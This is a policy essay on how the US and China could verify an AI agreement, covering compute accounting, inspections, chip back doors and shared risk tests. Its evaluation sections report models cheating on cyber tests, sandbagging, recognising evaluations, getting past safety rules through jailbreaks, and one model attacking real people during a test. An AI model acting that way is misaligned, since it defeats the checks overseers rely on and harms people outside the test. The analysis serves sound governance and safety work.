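Suppose a declared data centre has 50,000 of the chips in the worked example. In 90 days they provide 4.5 million chip-days, and a run of 10^26 operations needs 2.9 million of them. The operator can rule out such a run by accounting for about 36 per cent of the chips' time. If the compute needed to train the same model falls by two-thirds each year, the operator has to account for 79 per cent after one year and 93 per cent after two. By then routine maintenance and badly kept logs could leave enough unexplained time for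 a violation.

If a developer can train one model across several sites, it can combine the unexplained computing time at each of them. Companies and academic groups keep publishing better methods for this kind of training, mostly for ordinary commercial reasons. Barnett suggests limiting the size or memory of unmonitored clusters, and lowering that limit if the methods improve. A lower limit would give inspectors more sites to cover, and more of them would belong to universities and small companies.

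Inspectors could verify a log by rerunning a sample of the recorded work and checking whether the results match. They would need a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak the sample's contents, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". A simpler method is to limit how fast data can move between groups of chips. Each group could still answer users' questions, which takes little communication between groups, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing equipment, along with physical access to keep the limit in place.

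Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent sources of evidence. Three are technical:

- security features built into the chips, which could keep a protected record of their work
- devices that copy the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use from outside the chips

The other three depend on people. Staff could report violations through a protected whistleblower programme, inspectors could interview them, and each government would go on spying.

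Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, and interviews and spying have long precedents. All three technical methods need more research before they could withstand a government determined to get round them. The methods available now depend on somebody in a secret project being willing to talk, and a government can make that less likely by choosing loyal staff and keeping the project small.

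*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method for recording all the data that cross the link between a data centre and the outside world. Inspectors could later compare the record with what the operator had declared. The method would not help them find undeclared data centres.

Ansari reviewed 20 hardware methods and found that those most useful for a treaty are the least mature. Software can recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signs with 95 per cent accuracy when the data centre cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to disguise the work. Meters built into the chips to count operations would be better. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and another four years to get them into enough data centres. If the companies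 started now, the meters would be common between about 2032 and 2034, years too late for the dangers Amodei has in mind.

| Method | What it can establish | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | Who is building what, in outline | High feasibility (Krawec) | Covers only what people publish |
| Chip register | Who owns which chips, and where | Under a year (Scher and Thiergart) | Chips already sold |
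| Satellite images | Location of large data centres | Reliable above about 10 megawatts (Koopmanschap and Barten) | Small or hidden sites |
| On-site inspection | Whether declared chips are present | Usable now (Scher and Thiergart) | Needs access; fakes |
| Location by signal delay | Roughly where a chip is | About a year for export controls (Avellar and Grunewald) | May not withstand a government |
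| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | Ready (Baker and colleagues) | Loyal or frightened staff |
| Copying data between chips; outside sensors | Whether the declared work is the real work | Need research (Baker and colleagues) | Unproven against a determined government |
| Meters inside chips | How many operations a chip has done | Five and a half to eight years until common (Ansari) | No working prototype |

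Until the technology improves, governments could make up for much of what it lacks by giving inspectors more access. Inspectors who lived at a data centre, examined code and watched the equipment all day would need fewer monitoring devices. As a last resort, an owner could switch the chips off and inspectors could easily verify that they stayed off, but a very expensive data centre would then sit idle. More access might also let inspectors learn more about the models, which raises the question of secrecy.

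Some agreements would be hard to check even with good access to data centres. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, finds workable ways to verify many international rules on AI, but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. The understanding on military decisions that Bessent described in November would face this problem.

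### Models that already exist

Anyone can copy a finished model, whereas a state that wants a second bomb needs more plutonium. According to Barnett, the weights of the leading open models come to about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers also routinely make many copies during training. Even if a company deleted a dangerous model, it could not prove to a suspicious government that it had deleted every copy.

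Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run a single copy. If someone stole such a model or released it publicly, an agency's chip register would do little to contain it. Barnett therefore wants governments to restrict training before anyone produces a dangerous model. Any agreement would also need rules on releasing model weights. Beijing might object to these, since its draft export controls would make open-source releases easier to license.

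Developers can also get more out of an existing model by letting it work on a problem for longer, or by running many copies together. A rule that counted only training operations would miss this. According to a November 2026 analysis by Epoch AI, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Barnett's partial answer is that a model that becomes dangerous only when it uses a huge amount of compute will probably be running in a large data centre that the agency already monitors. But inspectors would then have to examine how companies use their models every day, which is much more intrusive than checking for a few enormous training runs.

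One use that inspectors would have to look for is AI research itself. A model that finds better training methods reduces the compute that the next developer needs, which is the quantity the agency is trying to count. Barnett thinks governments would have to restrict some research for a compute limit to last more than a few months. Fairly few people can advance the frontier at present, so inspectors could interview them regularly, but this would work much less well once AI systems were doing most of the research.

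## Whether inspection can expose cheating without exposing secrets

Inspectors who had enough access to a data centre to check it without special equipment would also learn how its models work. They could remember a good training method or leave with a copy of a model's weights, which isn't possible with a reactor's plutonium. A careless inspection could therefore give a rival the capabilities that the agreement was meant to limit.

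### The trade-off between transparency and security

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that rivals seldom limit their weapons mainly because inspections that could expose cheating would also expose secrets. Arming is expensive, so two governments that could keep the same balance of power for less money ought to agree to do so. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation for why they don't, fear of cheating, is incomplete, because each government could let the other inspect everything, and then neither would need trust. Governments refuse because inspectors looking for banned weapons also see other things, such as how to attack the base they are visiting.

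In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state can arm in secret and another tries to watch it. An agreement needs enough openness that the likelihood of detection deters cheating, but not so much that the watching state would rather break the agreement and exploit what it has learned. Any level of openness between this minimum and maximum will support an agreement, but if the minimum is above the maximum, no inspection scheme will satisfy both governments. In an appendix, they show that the main results hold when both states can arm.

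In the model, if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, the two states could always reach an agreement, even if cheating would quickly bring a decisive advantage. A state with perfect monitoring would know at once that its rival had begun to arm, so it would be no worse off than in an open race. A huge advantage from cheating on an AI agreement would therefore not rule one out by itself. But this result depends on immediate detection, and on the honest state being able to respond as fast as it could have without the agreement.

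Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three sets of negotiations over arms races that account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending in the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because shipyards took years to build them and spies could easily count them. Limits on aircraft and armies would have needed inspectors, since factories and conscripts could switch quickly from civilian to military work. Britain refused to admit inspectors, fearing they would reveal what the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard".

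The Allies supervised German disarmament closely after 1919, and British officials believed the supervision worked. Dodge and Hochberg cite the Treaty of Versailles as evidence that cheats prosper, but if those officials were right, the Allies could detect violations well enough and failed to act on them.

Iraq is the most troubling case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing UN inspectors. The inspectors wanted to enter palaces where Saddam Hussein lived and question the security office that had hidden the weapons and also guarded him. The CIA, which was trying to have him overthrown, had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he still had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. An international staff had not been enough to reassure Saddam. An AI agency would have to persuade Beijing and Washington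 that its inspectors were not working for the other side.

The Cold War cases fit less well. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but a similar one succeeded in 1972, when satellites could count the missiles. Negotiators on intermediate-range missiles narrowed their inspections and also found a sensor that could identify banned missiles leaving a factory without revealing the design of the permitted type. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that the sensor measured neutrons, and finds that AI has no comparable measurement that experts everywhere would accept.

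Soviet leaders under Gorbachev also decided that their generals opposed inspection mostly to hide waste and incompetence, so better methods were not the only cause. Coe and Vaynman have fewer records of what Soviet officials said in private than of what American officials said.

### What the critics answer

An older school of scholars blames domestic politics for the failures, especially hawks who demand impossible standards of proof. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks have a strong case only because the other side refuses inspections that would satisfy them. John Maurer, in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), points out that governments negotiate for advantage as well as for disarmament or stability, and that Nixon pursued several of these aims at once in the treaty on missile defences. In response to a related argument about American hopes of nuclear superiority, Coe and Vaynman say that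 even a government that wants superiority should prefer to get it cheaply.

Their reply is less persuasive for AI because it treats arming as a burden that both sides would like to avoid, while governments want frontier models for their economies as well as their armies. Between the wars, governments could have made limits on mechanised armies easy to check by banning all motor vehicles. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that their model leaves out the harm such a ban would have done to civilians.

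Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, asks why adversaries negotiate at all before asking how they could enforce a particular agreement. An occasional paper from NIPP (2026), the think tank where Dodge works, shares the late strategist Colin Gray's doubt that hostile governments will limit weapons they consider critical to their aims. It adds that Washington tends to overlook violations to protect the negotiating process. Better inspection equipment would not resolve either objection.

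The severity of the trade-off for AI depends partly on what else the inspected building is used for. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that civilian uses of a technology complicate inspection by changing what inspectors can learn and what they expose. A missile silo has one purpose, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germ weapons. Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, places AI data centres between these two in *Proving the Negative* (2026). They are large and visible, but the same chips may serve customers, intelligence analysts and the army. Daley warns that inspectors could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do secret work.

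Governments have sometimes protected secrets by excluding the most sensitive sites from inspection. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but, as Coe and Vaynman describe it, no monitoring of the military bases where explosives tests had reportedly taken place. Governments might similarly let an AI agency inspect commercial data centres but not military ones. The agency would then need other evidence that nobody was training a forbidden model on military computers.

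### How likely detection has to be

The sum behind Wagman's case for imperfect checks also shows how good an inspection has to be. With G for the gain from undetected cheating, L for the loss from being caught and p for the chance of detection, complying pays when:

p > G ÷ (G + L)

With G = 3 and L = 1, the chance of detection has to exceed 0.75 to deter cheating. With G = 1 and L = 3, it has to exceed only 0.25. A government might reach the lower figure with satellites and spies, but it would probably need people or equipment inside the buildings to reach the higher one. NIPP's complaint matters because if governments ignore violations, L is close to zero, and only near-certain detection will deter anyone.

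Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. Suppose an agency has three checks, each with a 40 per cent chance of detecting a given violation. If they are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.22. Together they detect about 78 per cent of violations, just enough for the case where G is three times L.

This only works if the checks fail for different reasons. If all three rely on the same list of data centres, none will detect violations at a site missing from the list. Suppose a quarter of violations happen at such sites, and each check still detects 40 per cent of all violations. Each check therefore detects about 53 per cent of violations at listed sites. Together, the three detect only about 67 per cent of all violations, which is no longer enough. If the three checks always succeed or fail together, they detect 40 per cent.

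Baker and colleagues note that a government trying to avoid detection will choose the violation inspectors are least likely to find, so a system of checks is only as strong as its weakest part. Good monitoring devices in a declared data centre, for example, do not help inspectors find a hidden one. False alarms are also a problem because, in Coe and Vaynman's model, honest governments have less reason to stay honest the more often they are punished by mistake.

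If the prospect of a decisive lead in AI made the gain from cheating 19 times the loss from being caught, the chance of detection would have to exceed 95 per cent. That would take six independent checks, each with a 40 per cent chance of detecting the cheating. The loss might also shrink, because a country that had gained military superiority would have less to fear from punishment. Daley adds that a government close to a lasting lead would have little reason to accept monitoring. He therefore considers a smaller bargain, in which both countries declare large training runs in advance but do not limit them.

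Only detection in time to act should count towards p. If inspectors find a forbidden training run after the developer has finished and copied the model, they have provided "information, not a warning", in Daley's words. If a monthly check had a 40 per cent chance of noticing a run in progress, a 90-day run would face three checks and inspectors would notice it 78 per cent of the time. If better algorithms cut the run to 30 days, it would face one check, and the chance of detection would drop to 40 per cent even though each check was as effective as before.

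### How six layers would protect secrets

Baker and colleagues' six sources of evidence are meant to let inspectors check whether computing work followed the rules without giving them the models, data or code. The three technical layers do this by sending sensitive material to a machine instead of a person. One technique uses a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from the fingerprint.

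A check could then work as follows:

1. The developer keeps its records and gives inspectors only the fingerprints.
2. Inspectors later pick some fingerprints at random.
3. The developer sends the matching records to a sealed computing facility, which confirms that they fit the fingerprints and reruns the work.
4. The facility tells the inspectors whether the results match and whether the work followed the rules.

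The developer can't invent a new history afterwards, because the inspectors already have the fingerprints. The inspectors also need to check only a few thousand records. In an example from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a developer has falsified one record in a thousand, and 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are.

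The same idea could protect a model during a test. Some recent chips offer "confidential computing", which keeps a program and its data in a sealed part of the chip that even the machine's owner can't read. Scher and Thiergart suggest that two governments approve the test program together and run it there, so that neither sees the other's secrets. Scher and Thiergart think simple versions could be ready soon, but doubt that existing chips would withstand an attack by a determined state.

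| Layer | How it would limit what inspectors learn | What both governments would have to believe in |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log their own work for confidential analysis | The chip's design, its maker and its software |
| Taps on the data passing between chips | A device looks for work that differs from the declaration | The tap and the computers that analyse its data |
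| Sensors for power use and similar signs | Inspectors compare total activity with declared work | The sensors, sealed servers and a separate trusted cluster |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report specified violations in private | The people who receive the reports |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors can keep their questions to compliance | The interviewers |
| National intelligence | Each government guards its own secrets | No shared equipment |

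The first three layers all depend on equipment that the inspected government believes doesn't leak secrets and the inspecting government believes nobody has tampered with. Baker and colleagues want engineers to develop openly published designs, ways to compare a finished chip with its plans, and tamper-resistant server cases. They also propose small clusters that both sides can guard. They have found plausible answers to every technical problem they identified, but many of the devices have not yet been built or seriously attacked.

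The human layers avoid most of the risk of exposing secrets. An engineer can tell an inspector that the company trained an undeclared model without explaining how. Baker and colleagues want whistleblower programmes to be narrow and private, so that staff report breaches of the agreement without revealing trade secrets. The chance of a report depends heavily on how many people know about the breach. If each of 100 people independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting, the chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for 20 people.

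Interviewers can look for contradictions between employees' accounts, though some employees may lie well. Baker and colleagues mention that improved lie detectors might help but warn that governments could abuse them. Interviews also give a foreign intelligence service a chance to meet and recruit people with valuable knowledge, which was one of the risks Saddam Hussein faced from inspections. A government might insist that its own official attend, and few employees would admit to cheating in front of that official.

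Governments can gather intelligence without sharing equipment, and they will do so whatever they sign. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have the United States and China each run its own verification effort, built on its intelligence services, alongside an international technical body. The treaty includes a promise not to interfere with these efforts, taken from Cold War missile agreements. It also suggests that governments may need to recognise AI whistleblowers as people at risk of persecution, presumably so they could seek refuge abroad. Neither government would have to take the agency's findings on trust if its own spies could confirm them, but spies may be reluctant to publish evidence that reveals how they got it.

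### The quarrel over back doors

Chinese regulators have already had to consider whether to trust American equipment. In 2025 the American congressman Bill Foster told Reuters that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the technology needed to track them after sale. Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, wanted rules for locating chips and stopping unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, introduced that May with Foster as a cosponsor, would require makers of advanced AI chips to provide ways to verify where the chips are.

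On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator demanded an explanation of "backdoor safety risks", according to Fortune (2025). In a statement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, it cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and claimed that American experts had revealed that the technology for locating Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

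American officials then made the denial harder for Chinese buyers to accept. In Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025), a senior official described discussions about software or physical changes to chips that would help locate them. Days later, news broke that American authorities had hidden trackers in some chip shipments. A Xinhua commentary said this showed the "instincts of a surveillance empire", according to Reuters' *China Calls US a 'Surveillance Empire' on Chip-Shipment Tracking* (2025). The trackers were in the shipments, so they aren't evidence of a back door in the chips, but they showed that Washington was willing to track hardware without telling the buyer.

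By December Nvidia had developed optional software to verify where its chips are. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (2025) reports that the software relies on confidential computing, which Scher and Thiergart want to use to keep models secret during tests. Chinese officials could therefore worry that this feature enables surveillance, even as it could reassure American officials about smuggling.

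Beijing has other reasons to complain. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) reports that Washington began to consider sales of the more powerful H200 to China case by case in January 2026. China then told its customs officers not to let the chips in. heise's *USA allow export, but China does not let second-rate AI chips in* says China was unwilling to settle for second-rate chips. A government that wants its companies to buy Chinese chips benefits from suspicion of American ones, whether or not it believes the back door exists.

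Even American lawmakers have had trouble finding out what the chips can do. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the proposed tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do it. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises his account from MIT Technology Review, whose questions Nvidia did not answer. If a cosponsor can't get a public answer from an American company, Chinese regulators have little reason to trust the company when it says its chips have no hidden functions.

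Foster also plans a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate advanced chips. If Congress passes such laws, Beijing will see a monitoring feature inside an American chip as part of a system for switching off China's computers. Baker and colleagues recognise this danger in their own proposals, because some hardware that checks compliance can also block forbidden work. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any such block.

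American officials would likewise have to trust the monitoring features on Chinese-made chips, and they would surely suspect the factories that made them. The first of the six layers therefore looks hardest for the two countries to share, though it could eventually give the most precise evidence.

### Equipment that needs less belief

Engineers can't easily prove that no one has tampered with a chip. In a 2026 survey cited in the *Fingerprinting* paper, Ilhan and colleagues found that no single method of checking a chip's design or manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent. Someone could hide a flaw in a component design bought from another company, alter the chemistry of a few transistors, or swap a part when the factory packages the chip. Software updates can't repair such changes after the chip is installed.

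*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which appeared at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026, proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" to avoid the problem. The device hashes all the traffic in and out of a data centre and sends only the fingerprints to the inspecting government. A passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light and does no computing, gives the inspected government a copy of everything sent to the inspectors. The inspected government can then calculate the fingerprints itself and confirm that nothing else was sent.

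The device must also stop the data centre's operator from smuggling out the results of secret work. The operator could hide a message in the timing of the centre's traffic, or in parts of each data packet that the sender can normally fill with any number. The device changes the timing and replaces those numbers with random ones. Both governments contribute to the random numbers through a digital coin-flip, so neither can choose them. The design does not require a processor that both governments trust.

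The design still needs physical monitoring to stop anyone from carrying results out on a drive or sending them through a hidden transmitter. Somebody also has to build and guard the sealed facility that reruns the work. Even with perfect fingerprints, inspectors would learn at least when a data centre was busy. Vaynman warned in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) that technology which improves monitoring does not always make agreement easier, because states can use the same information against each other. Daley applies this to AI, which could combine innocuous compliance reports with satellite images, hiring records and power use to work out a laboratory's schedule. A government also has to consider what a better model might infer from the same reports in five years.

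Daley fears a vicious circle in which a government worried about spying restricts access, and opponents of the agreement use the remaining doubt about compliance to demand more intrusive inspections, which increase the worry. He wants monitoring systems to let the inspected side verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of information in six limited verification tasks, but Daley cautions that these results don't show a whole system could withstand a state.

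The gateway was a specification when its designers published it, and no joint American and Chinese trial of similar equipment seems to have become public by early December 2026. Daley recommends short rounds of testing, beginning if necessary with separate national exercises. Scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas for the monitoring system of the 1996 nuclear test ban, and he thinks that is too long for AI. The gateway's designers say a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months. Each government could build one and invite the other's engineers to attack it in a third country, without letting anyone into a working data centre.

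## Whether rivals could judge a model's danger by the same tests

Sealed equipment might one day let both governments verify that a developer had run a particular test on a particular model. American and Chinese officials would still have to agree on what the result meant. The country whose companies were ahead would lose time whenever a test found a model dangerous, so its officials would look hard for faults in the test, and current tests have many.

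### What a risk evaluation consists of

A risk evaluation has four parts. Testers name a threat, for example a criminal who uses a model to break into a company's network. They build a test that stands in for the threat, and someone sets a threshold, a result above which the developer or the government has to act. Finally, the testers judge whether the precautions around the model, such as refusals, filters and identity checks on users, would keep people from using it in this way. AI companies call these precautions safeguards, but the IAEA uses that word differently.

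A model's score on a danger test depends a good deal on how much effort the testers put in, unlike the weight of a plutonium sample. Nuclear inspectors also already know what the threat is and how much plutonium is too much. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in 2023, had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025. In 2026 AISI found that raising the limit on the computing power a model may use during a test changes its measured ability and even how fast the whole field seems to advance. Two honest laboratories could therefore run the same test with different computing limits and report different levels of danger.

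Inferring a threat from a test result also involves some guesswork about what people could do with the model's help. A model may answer hard questions about growing a pathogen, but a novice with those answers could still fail in the laboratory. Cyberattacks are easier to test because the model can carry out the whole attack itself on a network the testers own.

### A cyberattack, from test to decision

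AISI builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and tells a model to break in. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that requires a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to AISI.

The institute then spent five months on a much harder range, Zero Energy. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the builders strengthened the security and did not plant a way in. The institute tested three OpenAI models with the cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol, the oldest, failed every time. GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra on all 12.

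The newest model typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, and its fastest run took a little over five hours and cost $50. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports these figures and quotes the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as having expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". But the conditions favoured the models. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the attacker a head start.

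OpenAI set the threshold. Under its rules, a model is "Critical" if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. Zero Energy is relevant mainly to the second. OpenAI does not specify how hardened a target must be, so somebody has to decide whether a simulated network with no defenders qualifies. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached the threshold.

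OpenAI also made the decision. In early August, after preliminary tests, it could not rule out that GPT-6.2 Astra was Critical. It delayed the release, tested its safeguards and security controls more heavily, and gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In mid-November it launched Astra with the Critical rating. AISI tested the model a few days before the launch and published its findings about two weeks after.

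This was fairly responsible by industry standards, but it would be hard to defend in an international agreement because one American company wrote the threshold, judged its own model against it and chose the response. The highest rating on its scale led to stronger precautions and a delay of some months. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask why the same rating should stop a Chinese model, and an agency could not answer until its members had agreed on what each rating required.

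### How far to trust the results

Testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which leaves little doubt that it has the ability. But a weaker model that could break into the same network once in 20 attempts would fail all 12 runs more than half the time (0.95^12 ≈ 0.54). A criminal who paid $168 a run could make 100 attempts with that model for about $17,000 and would almost certainly get in at least once (1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.99). An agency would probably spend most of its time clearing models, and these tests provide the weakest evidence for that kind of decision.

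Different tests of one model can also support different conclusions. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, describes tests on real software and hardware. The model solved 63 per cent of the challenges labelled easy, 30 per cent of the medium ones, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none of the elite ones. A government that wanted to restrict the model could cite the British result, and one that wanted to sell it could cite its failure on the elite challenges. The model also did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so human ideas of difficulty seem to be a poor guide to how a model will perform.

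Models can also behave in ways that make their scores misleading. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations. If a model finds the answer somewhere in the test environment and skips the attack, its score is too high. A developer trying to evade a treaty would instead want a model that deliberately does badly when tested. Researchers call this sandbagging, and AISI has run contests to compare ten methods of detecting it.

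Even a sound verdict soon goes out of date. Singer notes that models change after release, because developers update them and users discover new abilities, so a safety test cannot settle the matter as a crash test does for a car. Forecasts of the next model's abilities have also gone out of date quickly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, tasks would become about 2.8 times as long at the first rate and about 5.9 times as long at the second, so a committee that revised its thresholds once a year using the earlier estimate would have badly underestimated the growth.

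AISI's latest warning, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In one test before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it might be under evaluation in 96 per cent of runs, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so any agency's clean result is weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody knows how much weaker, and cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far such awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

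Testing a model can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cyber evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people by tampering with software they might install. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, for poor reasons, that its targets were part of a simulation. The paper advises evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to believe that nothing is real. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of them around the start of October, after tightening internet access and starting to monitor runs in real time, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). An international agency would run the same risk, and an escape from its laboratory could also reach an American or Chinese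 network.

Safeguards must be judged separately, because Zero Energy measured the models without them. Safeguards have improved. The UK government reported that AISI's testers needed only minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, in earlier models, but several hours in a later generation. They still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested.

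### Who could do the testing

The American body with the most experience testing AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have all agreed to let it evaluate advanced models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes its position as precarious. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations while the government carried out a new executive order. That order sets up classified tests of models' cyber abilities and asks developers for up to 30 days' access before release, but companies can decline.

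AISI publishes more and has a longer public record, but it too depends on companies' consent. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Anthropic released that model in September 2026 without submitting it to the institute, which the company had never done before. Beijing would also have doubts about a British evaluator, because Britain is an American ally and AISI has tested models jointly with its American counterpart since 2024.

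China's nominal counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which began work in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad and that it did not seem set up to test frontier models. It is a network of existing institutes centred on Tsinghua University, so the government did not have to choose one of them as the national champion. Some members, including Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, do run tests, but Singer and colleagues could not always tell what the tests involved or how good they were. The United States put the Beijing academy on a trade blacklist in 2025, which would make it an awkward partner for CAISI.

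The Asia Society finds an "expertise-authority gap" in both Washington and Beijing, where the people who can evaluate a model are not the officials who decide what happens to it. China's internet regulator already requires security assessments before companies offer chatbots to the public, but it mainly controls information. American export-control officials barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 because they feared that hostile users would get round its safety rules. Both governments can therefore act against a model, but neither has an office that can both measure the danger and order the response.

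This gap would limit an agency even if relations were good. Scientists from CAISI and Shanghai AI Lab might agree on a test fairly quickly, but neither group could promise that its government would act on the result. The Asia Society argues that leaders who approve talks without capable offices behind them get "a channel rather than a process", though it still regards the problem of trust as fundamental.

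### American verdicts on Chinese models

CAISI has already tested Chinese models without China's participation. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models. When testers used a common jailbreak, the most secure one complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof of American dominance. In July 2026 CAISI and AISI jointly found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability.

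Those findings may well be accurate, but the centre cannot look neutral to China when its minister treats the results as the score in a race that China is losing. The Asia Society, which supports the talks, calls American assessments of Chinese models "sometimes politicized". It also says that close cooperation between the American government and AI companies strengthens Beijing's belief that those companies are becoming part of the national-security state. China has judged American models too, as in the report of a backdoor in Claude.

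The two countries also have unequal access to each other's models. Leading Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, so CAISI can test these models without permission. Chinese testers cannot do the same with the strongest American models, because the companies do not release the weights. Chinese researchers argue that they cannot assess a system's safety without access to it. The Asia Society observes that this argument can easily sound to Washington like a demand for American technology.

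### What a common standard could cover

A standard is easier to share when neither government wants the ability that it restricts.

| Subject | What favours a shared standard | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Both would suffer if terrorists had such help | The test questions can themselves be dangerous |
| Cyberattack | Tests are well developed; criminals threaten both | Both governments attack networks and want good tools |
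| Loss of control | Neither gains from a model that disobeys its operators | Tests are immature, and models may recognise them |
| Speech and persuasion | Both worry about manipulation | They disagree about what people should be free to say |
| Military use | Both say that humans should stay involved | Neither would show the other its systems |

The Asia Society thinks chemical, biological and nuclear dangers may be the easiest subject for early technical exchange. Cyber dangers are more urgent, but American officials would be discussing attack methods with a government they accuse of breaking into American infrastructure. The two countries might still agree on a narrow rule, such as a common test of whether an AI agent attacks systems nobody told it to attack.

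Each country's testers already check models for speech that the other country would call ordinary politics. CAISI tested for Communist Party narratives while some members of the Chinese network tested for answers that damage China's national image. No wording is likely to reconcile these aims, so an agency would do better to leave political speech out of its tests.

Some American, European and Chinese scientists have tried to define red lines, which are things that no AI system should be able or allowed to do. In Beijing in March 2024, a group that included Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computing, proposed five. These would rule out systems that copy or improve themselves without approval, seek power, help design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their makers.

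Zero Energy shows that whether a company has crossed such a line can depend on how the line is worded. If it forbids models that can carry out a serious attack, OpenAI had arguably crossed it before GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale. If it only forbids companies from letting the public use that ability, OpenAI may have complied, as long as its safeguards work.

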